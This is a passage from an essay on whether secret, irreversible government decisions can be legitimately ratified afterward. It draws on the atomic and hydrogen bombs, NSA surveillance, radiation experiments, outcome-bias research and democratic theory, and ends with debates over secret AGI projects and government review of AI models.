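On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb and announced the decision the same day. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and for the next few months American officials argued in secret over whether to respond by developing a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Part of the secret got out in November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945, mentioned the weapon on television.

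Nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. Headings in Hewlett and Duncan's history refer to difficulties in the autumn of 1950 and "new hopes" the next spring, and the first full test came on 1 November 1952. Congress therefore had 33 months before the test in which it could have refused to pay. Its joint committee had known about the debate beforehand, and its chairman, McMahon, had pressed Truman to proceed. In July 1950, two weeks into the Korean War, Truman asked for $260 million to build plants that would make materials for atomic and hydrogen weapons, and Congress supplied the money.

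Members of Congress and voters came much closer to having a real choice about the hydrogen bomb than they had in 1945, because they heard about it while they could still stop it. But the report in which most of the advisers warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" stayed secret until the 1970s. A senator outside the joint committee could know that some scientists had doubts, but not that the government's own experts had advised against the program in those terms.

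### Wiretapping without warrants

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without the court orders that a 1978 law required. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders and told them to keep the program secret. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand, because he could not show the letter to a typist, and kept a sealed copy. Unable to consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities." None of the seven legislators briefed on the atomic bomb is known to have left a similar protest.

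The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, more than four years after it began. The paper had held the story for about a year at the administration's request. By then Bush had won reelection without voters knowing about the program, as Roosevelt had in 1944 while the atomic bomb project was secret.

Customers filed about forty lawsuits against the telephone companies that had helped. In July 2008 Congress passed a law that ended most of them. It required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received written assurances that the program was lawful. It also let the government continue much of the surveillance under looser court supervision. The Senate voted 66 to 32 against an amendment to remove the immunity, then passed the bill 69 to 28.

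Congress named what it was forgiving and could have let the lawsuits proceed, but it acted on poor information. Most members had not received a full briefing on the program. The same law ordered the agencies' inspectors general to review it, but the Senate voted 56 to 42 against delaying the companies' immunity until the results were in. The public version of the review, released exactly a year after Bush signed the law, reported that officials had difficulty citing cases in which the program had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success.

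Congress granted the immunity in 2008, before most courts had decided anything, whereas in Captain Little's case it had waited for the Supreme Court's ruling. Two lawyers who sued the government itself initially won $20,400 each in 2010 for unlawful wiretapping. An appeals court reversed the award in 2012 because Congress had never agreed to let people sue the government for such damages, and no official paid anything.

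### Phone records

The same program of 2001 collected records of Americans' domestic calls in bulk, including numbers, times and lengths but not what people said. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Newspapers reported part of the program that year. The public got proof in June 2013, more than eleven years after the collection started, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over call records.

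The government argued that Congress had ratified the program by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. A federal appeals court in New York disagreed in May 2015. Members of Congress could have read a classified summary in a secure room, but many had not known about the program, and the public could not have known. The judges thought Congress could hardly have approved a reading of the law that officials had kept secret. Justice Douglas had reasoned similarly about the camp budget in 1944.

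On 2 June 2015 Congress passed a law ending bulk collection, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate. The collection stopped that November. Under the new system the phone companies kept the records, and the agency needed a court's approval to search them.

This was a refusal, and it changed the program. Two circumstances made it easier. An independent federal board had reported in 2014 that it could find no terrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome, so members of Congress were not giving up a known success. Section 215 was also due to expire on 1 June 2015 unless Congress renewed it, so its supporters had to find the votes. An expiry date like this applies Gross's rule that silence does not count as approval.

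The refusal applied only to the future. No official lost their job for running the program, and the only person prosecutors charged over it was Snowden, for the leak.

### Apologies after fifty and eighty years

On 10 April 1945, the day Stimson and Groves were at Oak Ridge preparing for visits from Congress, an Army doctor there injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker recovering from a car accident. Nothing suggests that either man knew. Between then and 1947, doctors connected with the atomic project injected 18 hospital patients, most of them without their consent, to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium. The results helped them set safety limits for workers.

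The new Atomic Energy Commission could have disclosed the experiments, but in April 1947 one of its officials ordered that no document on human experiments be released if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." By then the secrecy was protecting the government from the people it had harmed. A House subcommittee described the injections and other experiments in 1986, to little effect. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients, and President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee two months later.

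The committee reported on 3 October 1995, half a century after Cade's injection. It counted about 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Many used harmless traces of radioactive material, but the committee condemned others, including the plutonium injections. Clinton apologized the same day. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million over 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium, only one of whom was still alive. The verdict was clear, but the Treasury paid for it because most of the doctors and officials responsible were dead or long retired.

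People exposed to fallout waited longer. The Army exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 without warning the New Mexicans who lived nearby. In 1990 Congress apologized to uranium miners and to people downwind of the later tests in Nevada, and offered them payments of $50,000 to $100,000, according to Native News Online. The program had paid $2.6 billion to 41,000 claimants when it expired in 2024 (Texas Public Radio, 2025). It had paid nothing to people exposed at Trinity. Here the expiry date hurt the victims, because the program ended when Congress failed to act.

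A law of 4 July 2025 revived the program and covered residents of the Trinity test area for the first time, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). Someone who spent a year in New Mexico between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can receive $100,000, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014), a web page since updated. Claimants need not prove that radiation caused the illness, and survivors can claim for the dead. By 17 November 2026 the government had approved more than 14,000 of the over 67,000 claims of all kinds filed since the revival and awarded more than $1 billion, according to the Justice Department (2026).

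These are large sums, but the vote is weak evidence of how Congress judged the test. Earlier attempts to extend the program had failed in the House. This one succeeded as part of a huge tax and spending bill that passed the Senate by 51 to 50, as Kimball (2025) notes in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*. A senator could have voted for the bill because of its tax cuts. Tina Cordova, who founded a group for New Mexicans exposed to fallout, also complains in the Albuquerque Journal's *As Trinity test anniversary looms, downwinders grateful for big political win* that the government has never assessed the damage.

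### Judging a decision by its result

The atomic bomb worked, while the phone program had no demonstrated success, and this difference may have affected both verdicts more than it should have. Psychologists call judging a decision by its result *outcome bias*. If two surgeons recommend the same operation with the same odds and one patient dies, that patient's surgeon did not make a worse decision than the other.

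Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision independently of its result. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical cases and rated each decision from −3, "incorrect and inexcusable," to 3, clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

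Across the matched pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher. Each student saw both versions of a case, well apart in the list, but many remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

The next experiments used a scale from −30 to 30. Forty-one people rated medical decisions, and good results raised their ratings by 3.5 to 5 points. Another 40 rated simple gambles, in which nobody could suspect the decision-maker of knowing something extra. They rated a man's decision to turn down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey used ratings only from people who agreed that results should not affect how they rated decisions. These 29 people still rated the lucky decisions 2.9 points higher.

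Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They published their analysis plan beforehand. On the original scale of −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 people who thought the outcome should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only replication.

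One finding is particularly relevant to officials, who take risks with other people's lives. When the operation succeeded, the decision was rated almost the same whether the patient or the physician had made it, but when it failed, the patient's own decision scored 0.90 and the physician's 0.45. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the experiment cannot separate extra credit for success from extra blame for failure. It also used a single medical story, and a hospital case is very different from a world war.

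Baron and Hershey point out that someone who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat the result as a clue to whether the decision was good, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Most people judging a secret program are in that position. A citizen in August 1945 did not know the odds Groves had faced, and could sensibly take the bomb's success as a sign that he had known what he was doing. People have less reason to rely on the result as the records come out.

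### If the bomb had failed

James Byrnes, who coordinated the war economy as head of the Office of War Mobilization, expected Congress to judge the project by its result. On 3 March 1945 he wrote to Roosevelt that spending was approaching two billion dollars with no definite assurance of a weapon. Six days earlier, the War Department memorandum had described growing impatience in Congress. Byrnes thought the committees might keep cooperating in secret while the war lasted, but he warned that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism."

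He proposed that a few outside scientists review the work, because even eminent scientists might carry on with a project rather than admit that it had failed. Stimson thought this silly. In his 1947 Harper's article, he wrote that he answered Roosevelt's questions by listing the scientists already involved, four of them Nobel laureates. He was appealing to trust, as Patterson had just done with Engel, and the list did not address the concern that eminent scientists might not admit failure.

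Suppose the Trinity test had failed and Japan had surrendered a few months later without the bomb. Roosevelt's 1942 decision would have been no more or less wise, since he would have made it with the same information, but Congress would probably have treated it very differently. Baron and Hershey remark that governments seldom set up inquiries into policies that turn out well. Consistent with this, the Congress of 1945 investigated Pearl Harbor for months and published the hearings in dozens of volumes, but held no comparable inquiry into the decision to use the atomic bomb.

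Congress's treatment of smaller wartime failures suggests how far it might have gone if it had judged the bomb project a failure. In 1943 and 1944 Truman's committee attacked Canol, an Army pipeline in northwestern Canada that cost about $134 million and delivered little oil. Brehon Somervell, the general responsible, remained the Army's head of supply. In 1947 the same committee, under another chairman, summoned Howard Hughes to explain some $40 million in aircraft contracts that had produced no planes for the war, but he was not convicted of anything.

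A failed bomb would have cost about fifteen times as much as Canol, so the hearings would surely have been harsher. The most likely outcome was a long public inquiry, several ruined reputations and tighter rules on secret appropriations. Prosecutions seem unlikely because Congress had voted most of the money. The leaders of both parties also had reason to restrain an inquiry. When the Republicans won the House in 1946, Joseph Martin, who had helped to get the money through in 1944, became Speaker, and Taber, who had helped to quiet Engel, took over the Appropriations Committee.

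The test removed the danger by proving that the bomb was "not an expensive failure," as Anders (1988) puts it in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*. Fear of an inquiry may also have made officials more eager to use the weapon. Szilard later recalled that when he visited Byrnes in May 1945 to argue for restraint, Byrnes asked how anyone could get Congress to fund atomic research without showing results for the money already spent. This is an opponent's recollection, and a successful test or a demonstration might also have satisfied Congress. Still, officials who expect to be judged by results have a reason to produce them, and in 1945 the most convincing result available was the end of the war.

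### How often anyone refused

| Program | Decided or begun | Public learned | Later verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb | January 1947 | May 1948, after 16 months | Parliament acquiesced | Nothing; the next government followed the same budgeting precedent |
| American hydrogen bomb | January 1950 | The same day | Congress funded it | The program grew |
| British hydrogen bomb | July 1954 | February 1955, after nearly 7 months | Parliament debated it before the first test | The program continued |
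| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 | December 2005, after 4 years | Congress gave companies immunity in July 2008 | Most lawsuits ended; surveillance continued under a new law |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 | June 2013, after more than 11 years | Congress rejected it in June 2015 | Collection stopped; no official lost a post |
| Plutonium injections | April 1945 | 1993 in detail, after 48 years | A committee condemned them and the president apologized in 1995 | $4.8 million over 12 people |
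| Fallout from Trinity | July 1945 | August 1945, though not the full harm | Congress extended compensation in July 2025, after 80 years | $100,000 for each successful claimant |

Refusal was possible, since Congress stopped the bulk collection of phone records and the government repudiated the plutonium injections. But legislators did not stop any of the three weapons programs, though they learned of each weapon at least two years before its first test. The delay in telling them does not by itself explain their approval. Most of them probably wanted the weapons while the Soviet Union was building its own. No responsible official in the seven cases lost a job, paid a fine or went to prison because of a later verdict. Gross's model depends on officials fearing such penalties, and they have little reason to do so based on these cases.

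Seven cases from two countries, several of them overlapping, cannot establish a rule. The sample is also skewed because it leaves out programs that are still secret. Insiders are more likely to leak programs that trouble them, so the known cases may include too many that the public would reject. But a program that failed quietly may never have come out, and if Byrnes was right about Congress, it would have drawn the harshest verdict.

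## Whether an irreversible act can be ratified

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records by changing a law, but no law could undo the bombing of Hiroshima. When nobody can undo the main effects of a decision without unacceptable harm or expense, it is doubtful that people who learn of it later have anything left to approve.

A parliament can repeal almost any law, but the law's effects may remain. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German study of reversibility in democratic theory, therefore separates revising a decision from reversing its consequences. Some consequences are strictly irreversible, because no amount of money or effort can restore the lost options. Others are irreversible only in practice, because the cost of going back deters a society that would prefer to do so. A high price alone does not make a consequence irreversible in practice.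 Taking down the Palace of the Republic in Berlin cost more than 100 million euros, but Andrae does not call that prohibitive, since the country was willing to pay.

### Four ways an act passes beyond recall

The atomic bomb became irreversible in four ways, and they leave later judges with different amounts of room.

The two bombs killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians, and no later vote by Congress could undo those deaths. Andrae treats war as the extreme case of irreversibility because of the lives it takes.

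Until July 1945 nobody knew for certain that an atomic bomb would work. After 6 August every government knew, and the United States could not have taken that knowledge back by scrapping its weapons or withdrawing Smyth's book. Knowledge of how to build a bomb is less durable. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of weapons design consists of practiced judgment that nobody has fully written down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Losing the knowledge this way would take decades, though, and the new designers would already know that a bomb could work.

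*Institutions and rivals have adapted.* Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government set up a special committee to speed up work on its own bomb. By 1947 Britain had started a bomb program too, and the United States had an atomic energy commission, a chain of factories and a military that planned around the weapon. These effects are irreversible only in practice. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them at the start of the 1990s, but it had no nuclear-armed enemy next door. Andrae describes how earlier choices can accumulate until one option is better than all the others, even if another would have been better at the start.

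By the time people are asked to ratify the act, they have changed. The Americans who judged the bomb in August 1945 had just won a war with it, and some believed it had saved their lives. Officials who asked the same people in 1943 would have found a public with different fears and different things to be grateful for.

In 1946, Congress had a real choice only about the institutions, which it could still change, though not without drawbacks. A separate problem arises when a decision changes the people who later judge it. They may have plenty of power to act, but their approval may itself be a result of the decision.

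### Offe on majorities that cannot change their minds

West Germans argued over irreversible decisions in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when large protest movements opposed nuclear power plants and the stationing of new American missiles. Parliament approved the missiles in November 1983. Some protesters broke the law and claimed a right to resist measures that elected majorities had properly passed. The political sociologist Claus Offe examined the limits of majority rule in a 1984 essay, which he republished in *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (2003).

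The argument starts from the premise that people who are outvoted have reason to obey because they may win next time and reverse the result. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Andrae quotes, considers it the essential feature of democracy that "nothing is decided definitively." An irreversible decision removes this reason to obey, because the losers can't undo it even if they later become the majority. Offe's example was radioactive waste, which, according to a passage Andrae quotes, will fix the living conditions of later generations for thousands of years as though it were a fact of nature. A new majority can shut the reactors, but it must still guard the waste. Offe put military and armaments decisions in the same class.

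Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, draws on Offe's essay to predict that the more irreversible a decision looks, the less willing an outvoted minority will be to accept it. Acceptance can exist without legitimacy, however. Vobruba borrows a distinction from the sociologist Georg Simmel: a minority may go along because it recognizes the decision as one made for the whole community, or because it has concluded that resistance "would be of no avail," which Vobruba calls subjugation. Someone who disliked the bombing of Hiroshima and said nothing in August 1945 may well have been in the second position, so acquiescence in an irreversible act is even weaker evidence of approval than acquiescence usually is.

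In his reply to the protesters, the legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius argued that a society most needs a binding procedure when the stakes are highest, because people don't start civil wars over minor disputes (Zippelius, Lohmar and Strübel 1987). He therefore rejected some theorists' claim that citizens agree to majority rule only for normal business and not for questions of survival. If the majority may not decide such questions, he argued, some minority will decide them on the basis of its own claim to know better.

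Zippelius's reply is a strong answer to protesters who want a veto, but it does not remove Offe's difficulty. Zippelius himself defends democracy as a process of trial and error, in which decisions remain open to revision and today's minority may become tomorrow's majority. He and Offe both start from the premise that decisions can be revised, but they disagree about what to do when one cannot be.

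Another reply is that democratic decisions are often irreversible. A town that closes a school cannot give the children back the years they spent elsewhere, and a parliament cannot bring back the people killed in an ordinary war. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If Roosevelt had declined to build the bomb in 1942 and Germany had built one, no later vote in Congress could have undone the mistake. A rule against irreversible decisions would therefore forbid both acting and declining to act in the cases that matter most.

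The German disputes did not turn out as Offe's grouping would suggest. A 1987 treaty scrapped the missiles. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but still has no permanent place to put the waste. Opponents of the missiles feared a war, which would have been irreversible, but it did not happen. In many arms decisions, governments can likewise withdraw the weapons as long as nobody has used them.

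Whatever a government has done, voters also keep the power to remove it. Hofmann and Dreier (1989), in *Repräsentation, Mehrheitsprinzip und Minderheitenschutz*, observe that elections both legitimate rule and limit it to a fixed period, which makes the rule itself reversible. This power is valuable, but the waste remains after voters dismiss the government that produced it.

Offe's argument survives only as a matter of degree. The larger and more permanent a decision's effects, the less a bare majority settles. According to Chaloupek (2004), in a review also titled *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe proposed to modify majority rule rather than abandon it, for instance with federal procedures or by letting people decide whether a question should go to a vote at all. Chaloupek found some of these proposals vague and unconvincing.

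Neither side's argument in this dispute does much to justify a secret decision. Offe doubted that even an open vote could settle an irreversible question. Zippelius defended the open vote because he distrusted small groups that claim superior insight, and the Interim Committee of 1945 was such a group.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Offe's argument gives no way to weigh permanence against urgency. Economists have studied that problem in decisions about dams and wilderness. A government that floods a valley and then learns it was precious cannot use that knowledge, whereas one that waits and learns the valley was nothing special can still build the dam. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry adds to the value of waiting, even for someone who does not mind risk. The OECD defines this added value, called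 quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The value of learning is how much better you can expect to do by choosing after you learn how things stand than by choosing on what you know today. Waiting is worthwhile if that value exceeds what you lose by delaying.

Suppose an act has a 60 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 percent chance of losing 100, and that anyone who waits will learn which result it would have before deciding whether to act.

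| Choice | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait and learn, at a cost of 10 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 | 50 |
| Act now, able to undo a bad result and lose only 20 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 | 52 |
| Wait and learn, at a cost of 60 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 60 | 0 |

Acting now looks reasonable compared with doing nothing, because 20 is more than zero, but poor compared with waiting to learn more. Learning is worth 40 in this example because it avoids a 40 percent chance of losing 100. Waiting is therefore better than acting at once whenever the delay does less than 40 in harm, but worse if it does 60.

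A second measure, associated with the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, can give a different number for the same case. Quasi-option value is the worth of learning to someone who is going to wait anyway, which is 40 here. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 30 when delay costs 10. Fisher (1997) examined how the two measures are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and Traeger (2014) worked out the exact relation in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

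In the third row of the table, being able to undo a bad result raises the value of acting now from 20 to 52, slightly more than waiting is worth. Officials in a hurry therefore have good reason to look for a first step they can reverse. The Manhattan Project began with such a step. Officials agreed only on research and pilot plants, and Roosevelt could have stopped there. The government could not have recovered the money, but it would have lost little. Bombing a city had no comparable first step, although a demonstration on uninhabited ground would have come closer to one.

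The decision in the example also depends heavily on the estimated loss from delay, since officials should wait if it is 30 and act if it is 50. In a secret program, the people who make that estimate are usually those who want to go ahead, and nobody outside can check it. Secrecy also makes waiting less useful, because fewer people can discover a mistake during the delay. The estimate is therefore a material fact. People who later judge the decision need to know how much officials thought would be lost by waiting and what they expected to learn from it, preferably from a record made at the time.

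Nobody can reliably quantify the harms and benefits of waiting in August 1945. Delay would have meant more deaths, since the war was killing soldiers, prisoners and civilians across Asia every day, and those deaths were irreversible too. But waiting might also have been informative, since the invasion of Japan was not due to begin until November and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. The case for waiting is stronger for Nagasaki, because a few more days would have given the Japanese government time to absorb both the first bomb and the Soviet attack. Defenders of the second bomb answer that it was dropped quickly to persuade Japan that the United States had many more.

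The calculation is seriously limited because it adds gains and losses together as though the same people received both. In 1945 the people who stood to gain most from acting quickly and the people who would lose everything if the act was a mistake lived in different countries.

Outcome bias can also mislead later judges. In the example, acting at once wins 100 three times out of five, and a public that sees only the win will approve, even when waiting was clearly the better choice.

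### Approval that the act itself produces

The problem of changed judges arose in the philosophical debate over paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter argued that a person's later consent can justify the interference, just as prior consent would have. On this view, a woman dragged away from a cliff edge has no complaint if she later says she is glad of it. Carter saw that this could excuse too much, because someone could be brainwashed into being grateful for the brainwashing. She therefore did not count consent that the interference had manufactured.

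Donald VanDeVeer replied in the same journal two years later, and Tziporah Kasachkoff argued in 1994 that gratitude does not make paternalism acceptable. One difficulty is that nobody has consented at the moment of the interference, so whether the act is justified seems to depend on something that may never happen. If the woman dies before she consents, the act stays unjustified, and if she changes her mind twice, its status apparently changes each time. It seems more natural to think that she gives up her complaint against her rescuer by consenting, but that whether he had good reason to act depends on what he knew on the cliff.

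Carter's exception is also hard to define, because nearly all later approval is partly a result of the act. A child made to learn to read comes to value reading because of the lessons, and nobody thinks this makes her approval of them suspect. Learning to read seems to differ from brainwashing because it gives her more ways to judge her teachers, including harshly. Approval is suspect when the act has removed people's means of disagreeing, or has made them depend on thinking well of it.

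Jefferson's guardian analogy is less reassuring in this light, because the ward who approves the land purchase was raised by the guardian. The American public of 1945 was somewhere between the reader and the brainwashed man. Victory gave people a strong motive to approve, and official statements had shaped what they knew. But they could still object, and within about a year Hersey's readers had new reasons to do so.

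Carter's account of paternalism requires consent from the person whose rights the interference overrode. The secret spending overrode the rights of the American public and its representatives, who could decide afterward to drop the complaint. But the bombing overrode the rights of the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so an American who approved of it was forgiving something done to somebody else.

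### Affirming a past that people owe their lives to

Paul Fussell, later a well-known literary critic, was a 21-year-old infantry lieutenant in the summer of 1945 and expected to take part in the invasion of Japan. In a 1981 essay, later titled "Thank God for the Atom Bomb," he recalled that he and other soldiers wept with relief at the news of the bomb because they were going to live. It would be odd to tell someone in his position that he ought to regret the bomb.

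The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains why in *The View from Here* (2013). In a case he takes from Derek Parfit, a girl of fourteen decides to have a child, though she has good reasons to wait until she can give a child a better start. Years later she loves her son, who would not exist if she had waited. Wallace argues that she cannot now wish, all things considered, that she had decided otherwise. If she is glad without reservation that her son exists, she is committed to being glad of whatever his existence required. Wallace calls this pressure the affirmation dynamic.

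Wallace holds that she can affirm her decision and still judge it unjustified, because the reasons against it were good ones when she made it and her love for her son came later. He extends the point to history. People whose most valued pursuits depend on unjust social arrangements may be unable to wholly wish the injustice away. He regards this as a disturbing feature of human life that offers no comfort to the unjust.

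This is the best account of what is missing from much later approval of the bomb. Fussell's gladness was sincere and well informed, and he had a great deal at stake. But it settles only whether he could wish the bomb away, not whether Truman and Stimson had sufficient reason to use it. It also depends on the assumption that the invasion would have gone ahead and killed him, which historians dispute.

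One can resist Wallace's argument at its first step. A man who met his wife in a hospital ward can be glad he met her and still be sorry about the epidemic that put them both there, particularly if it killed thousands of others. Wallace would answer that if the man cannot wish his marriage away, he cannot consistently wish the epidemic away either. Perhaps so, but then his attachment only shows how much his own life matters to him, and other people can learn nothing about the epidemic from it.

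Almost no one born after 1945 would exist without the bomb, because any large change in that year's events would have altered who met whom. This includes the children of Hiroshima's survivors, and all of these people owe their existence equally to the war that the bomb ended. Owing one's existence to an event does not amount to approving it, or everyone alive would have ratified every great crime of the past. In practice, the debt seems to do little to make people approve of the bomb, since most of the Americans in Pew's 2025 poll did not call the bombing justified.

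### The dead and the unborn

The people killed in the bombing had the strongest claim to judge it, and they never could. The closest thing to a verdict from the victims' side came from a Japanese court. Ryuichi Shimoda and four other survivors sued their own government, which had given up Japanese claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty. In December 1963 the Tokyo District Court found that the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law, but it awarded the survivors nothing because it held that individuals could not bring claims under that law. A court in the defeated country was hardly a neutral judge, but it heard arguments from both sides and gave reasons, which no American court or congressional committee has done on the same question.

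Future people will be able to judge the decision, but only after it has been made. Andrae suggests thinking of reversibility as a way to include them, as though they and everyone now alive took part in an imaginary vote. But people who imagine such a vote tend to assume the voters would agree with them. Leaving future people a wide range of options is more reliable because nobody has to guess what they would choose.

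### What later judges can still do

People who cannot undo an act can still blame those responsible. Offe, whom Andrae quotes, thought the living could feel wholly untouched by blame from later generations they will never meet. But the officials who made the bomb behaved as though they did care. Stimson spent part of his retirement on a defense of the decision, and Groves was still giving his version twenty years later. Blame after death is a mild penalty, but it reaches people who are safe from every other kind. It can also backfire, because a leader who wants to be remembered has a motive to do something permanent.

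Compensation is possible as long as some victims or their families are alive, as the late payments for fallout from the Trinity test show. It cannot restore a life, but it makes a government admit whom it harmed and shifts some of the loss back to the country that chose to impose it. The United States has never paid compensation to the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a group.

Correcting the record is easier and may achieve more. It cannot help the dead, but it lets people withdraw approval they gave based on a false account. It also weakens a bad precedent, because later officials will find it harder to cite the bomb as a success of secret government once the target committee's minutes are public. This works only if someone keeps the documents, including those that record doubts and rejected alternatives.

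Later judges can also bind their successors, which is the only response that affects the next decision. But this also narrows their successors' options. Andrae cites North Carolina's constitution of 1776, under which the bill of rights "ought never to be violated on any pretense whatsoever." A procedural rule narrows those options less. If a legislature requires officials to get a named body's consent before taking an irreversible step, its successors can still take the step, and they can repeal the rule if it proves unworkable.

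Congress had this opportunity in 1946, but it delayed only commercial uses of atomic energy and set no such condition on using another bomb.

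## Whether secret decisions about transformative AI could be ratified later

Congress could still require a vote before anyone takes an irreversible step with transformative AI, because it knows the technology is coming. In 1943 members could not debate the atomic bomb without alerting Germany, but every government now knows that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. However, outsiders do not know how capable the unreleased models are, or everything that officials have privately asked the companies to do.

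### Arguments over a secret project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 in his 2024 essay *The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to vote trillions of dollars for chips. This was mainly a forecast, but he also defended the project, arguing that China would otherwise steal the models, that competing companies would rush past dangers, and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

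In a footnote, Aschenbrenner recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. This is true of Truman, but Henry Wallace, the vice president before him, knew from the start. Aschenbrenner thinks the country should probably not repeat this secrecy, and suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. He would therefore keep the work secret but not the project's existence. The Quebec Agreement, his model for an alliance of democracies, is less reassuring, since a senator called it intolerable when he finally learned of it.

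In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted Congress to establish the program, and so to authorize it in advance. The quoted wording emphasizes speed rather than secrecy.

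Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, expects secrecy even without a government project. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he guesses that companies typically announce a major new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to hide AGI longer, because they would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors speeding up. A few dozen people would check whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Even if the AI worked as intended, that group would hold extraordinary power over everyone else.

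Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He now believes they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China would discover a secret project, as the Soviet Union discovered the Manhattan Project. He proposes that companies publish what their best internal models can do and why they consider those models safe, and let thousands of outside researchers test them under monitoring, while guarding the models against theft.

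Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that AGI will be useful across the whole economy and is not mainly a weapon. Martell has worked in defense himself, as the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. He and Chessen fear that a secret military program would destroy public trust in AI, much as nuclear power suffered from its association with bombs. They prefer the Apollo program as a precedent. It was public and civilian-led and, like the Manhattan Project, cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year. Apollo shows that a government can race a rival in public. But an AI model, unlike a moon rocket, can be stolen by copying a file, so a public program would still need to protect its models. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

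A vote in Congress would still leave out most of the people affected. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) points out that the United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a nationalized project would give everyone else no ownership or influence. He would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in AGI companies. This would give some foreigners a vote, although rich investors would have far more votes than poor ones.

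### What the government has done instead

By early December 2026 the United States had announced no Manhattan Project for AI, and private companies were still building the most advanced models. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump met their executives in late September and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. On 4 October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reporting to the president and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he did not explain its powers or who would oversee it.

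The government also runs a voluntary review of models before their release, but officials had not published its details by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and finds it unclear why officials hide it, though he approves of how they have handled the risks to encryption.

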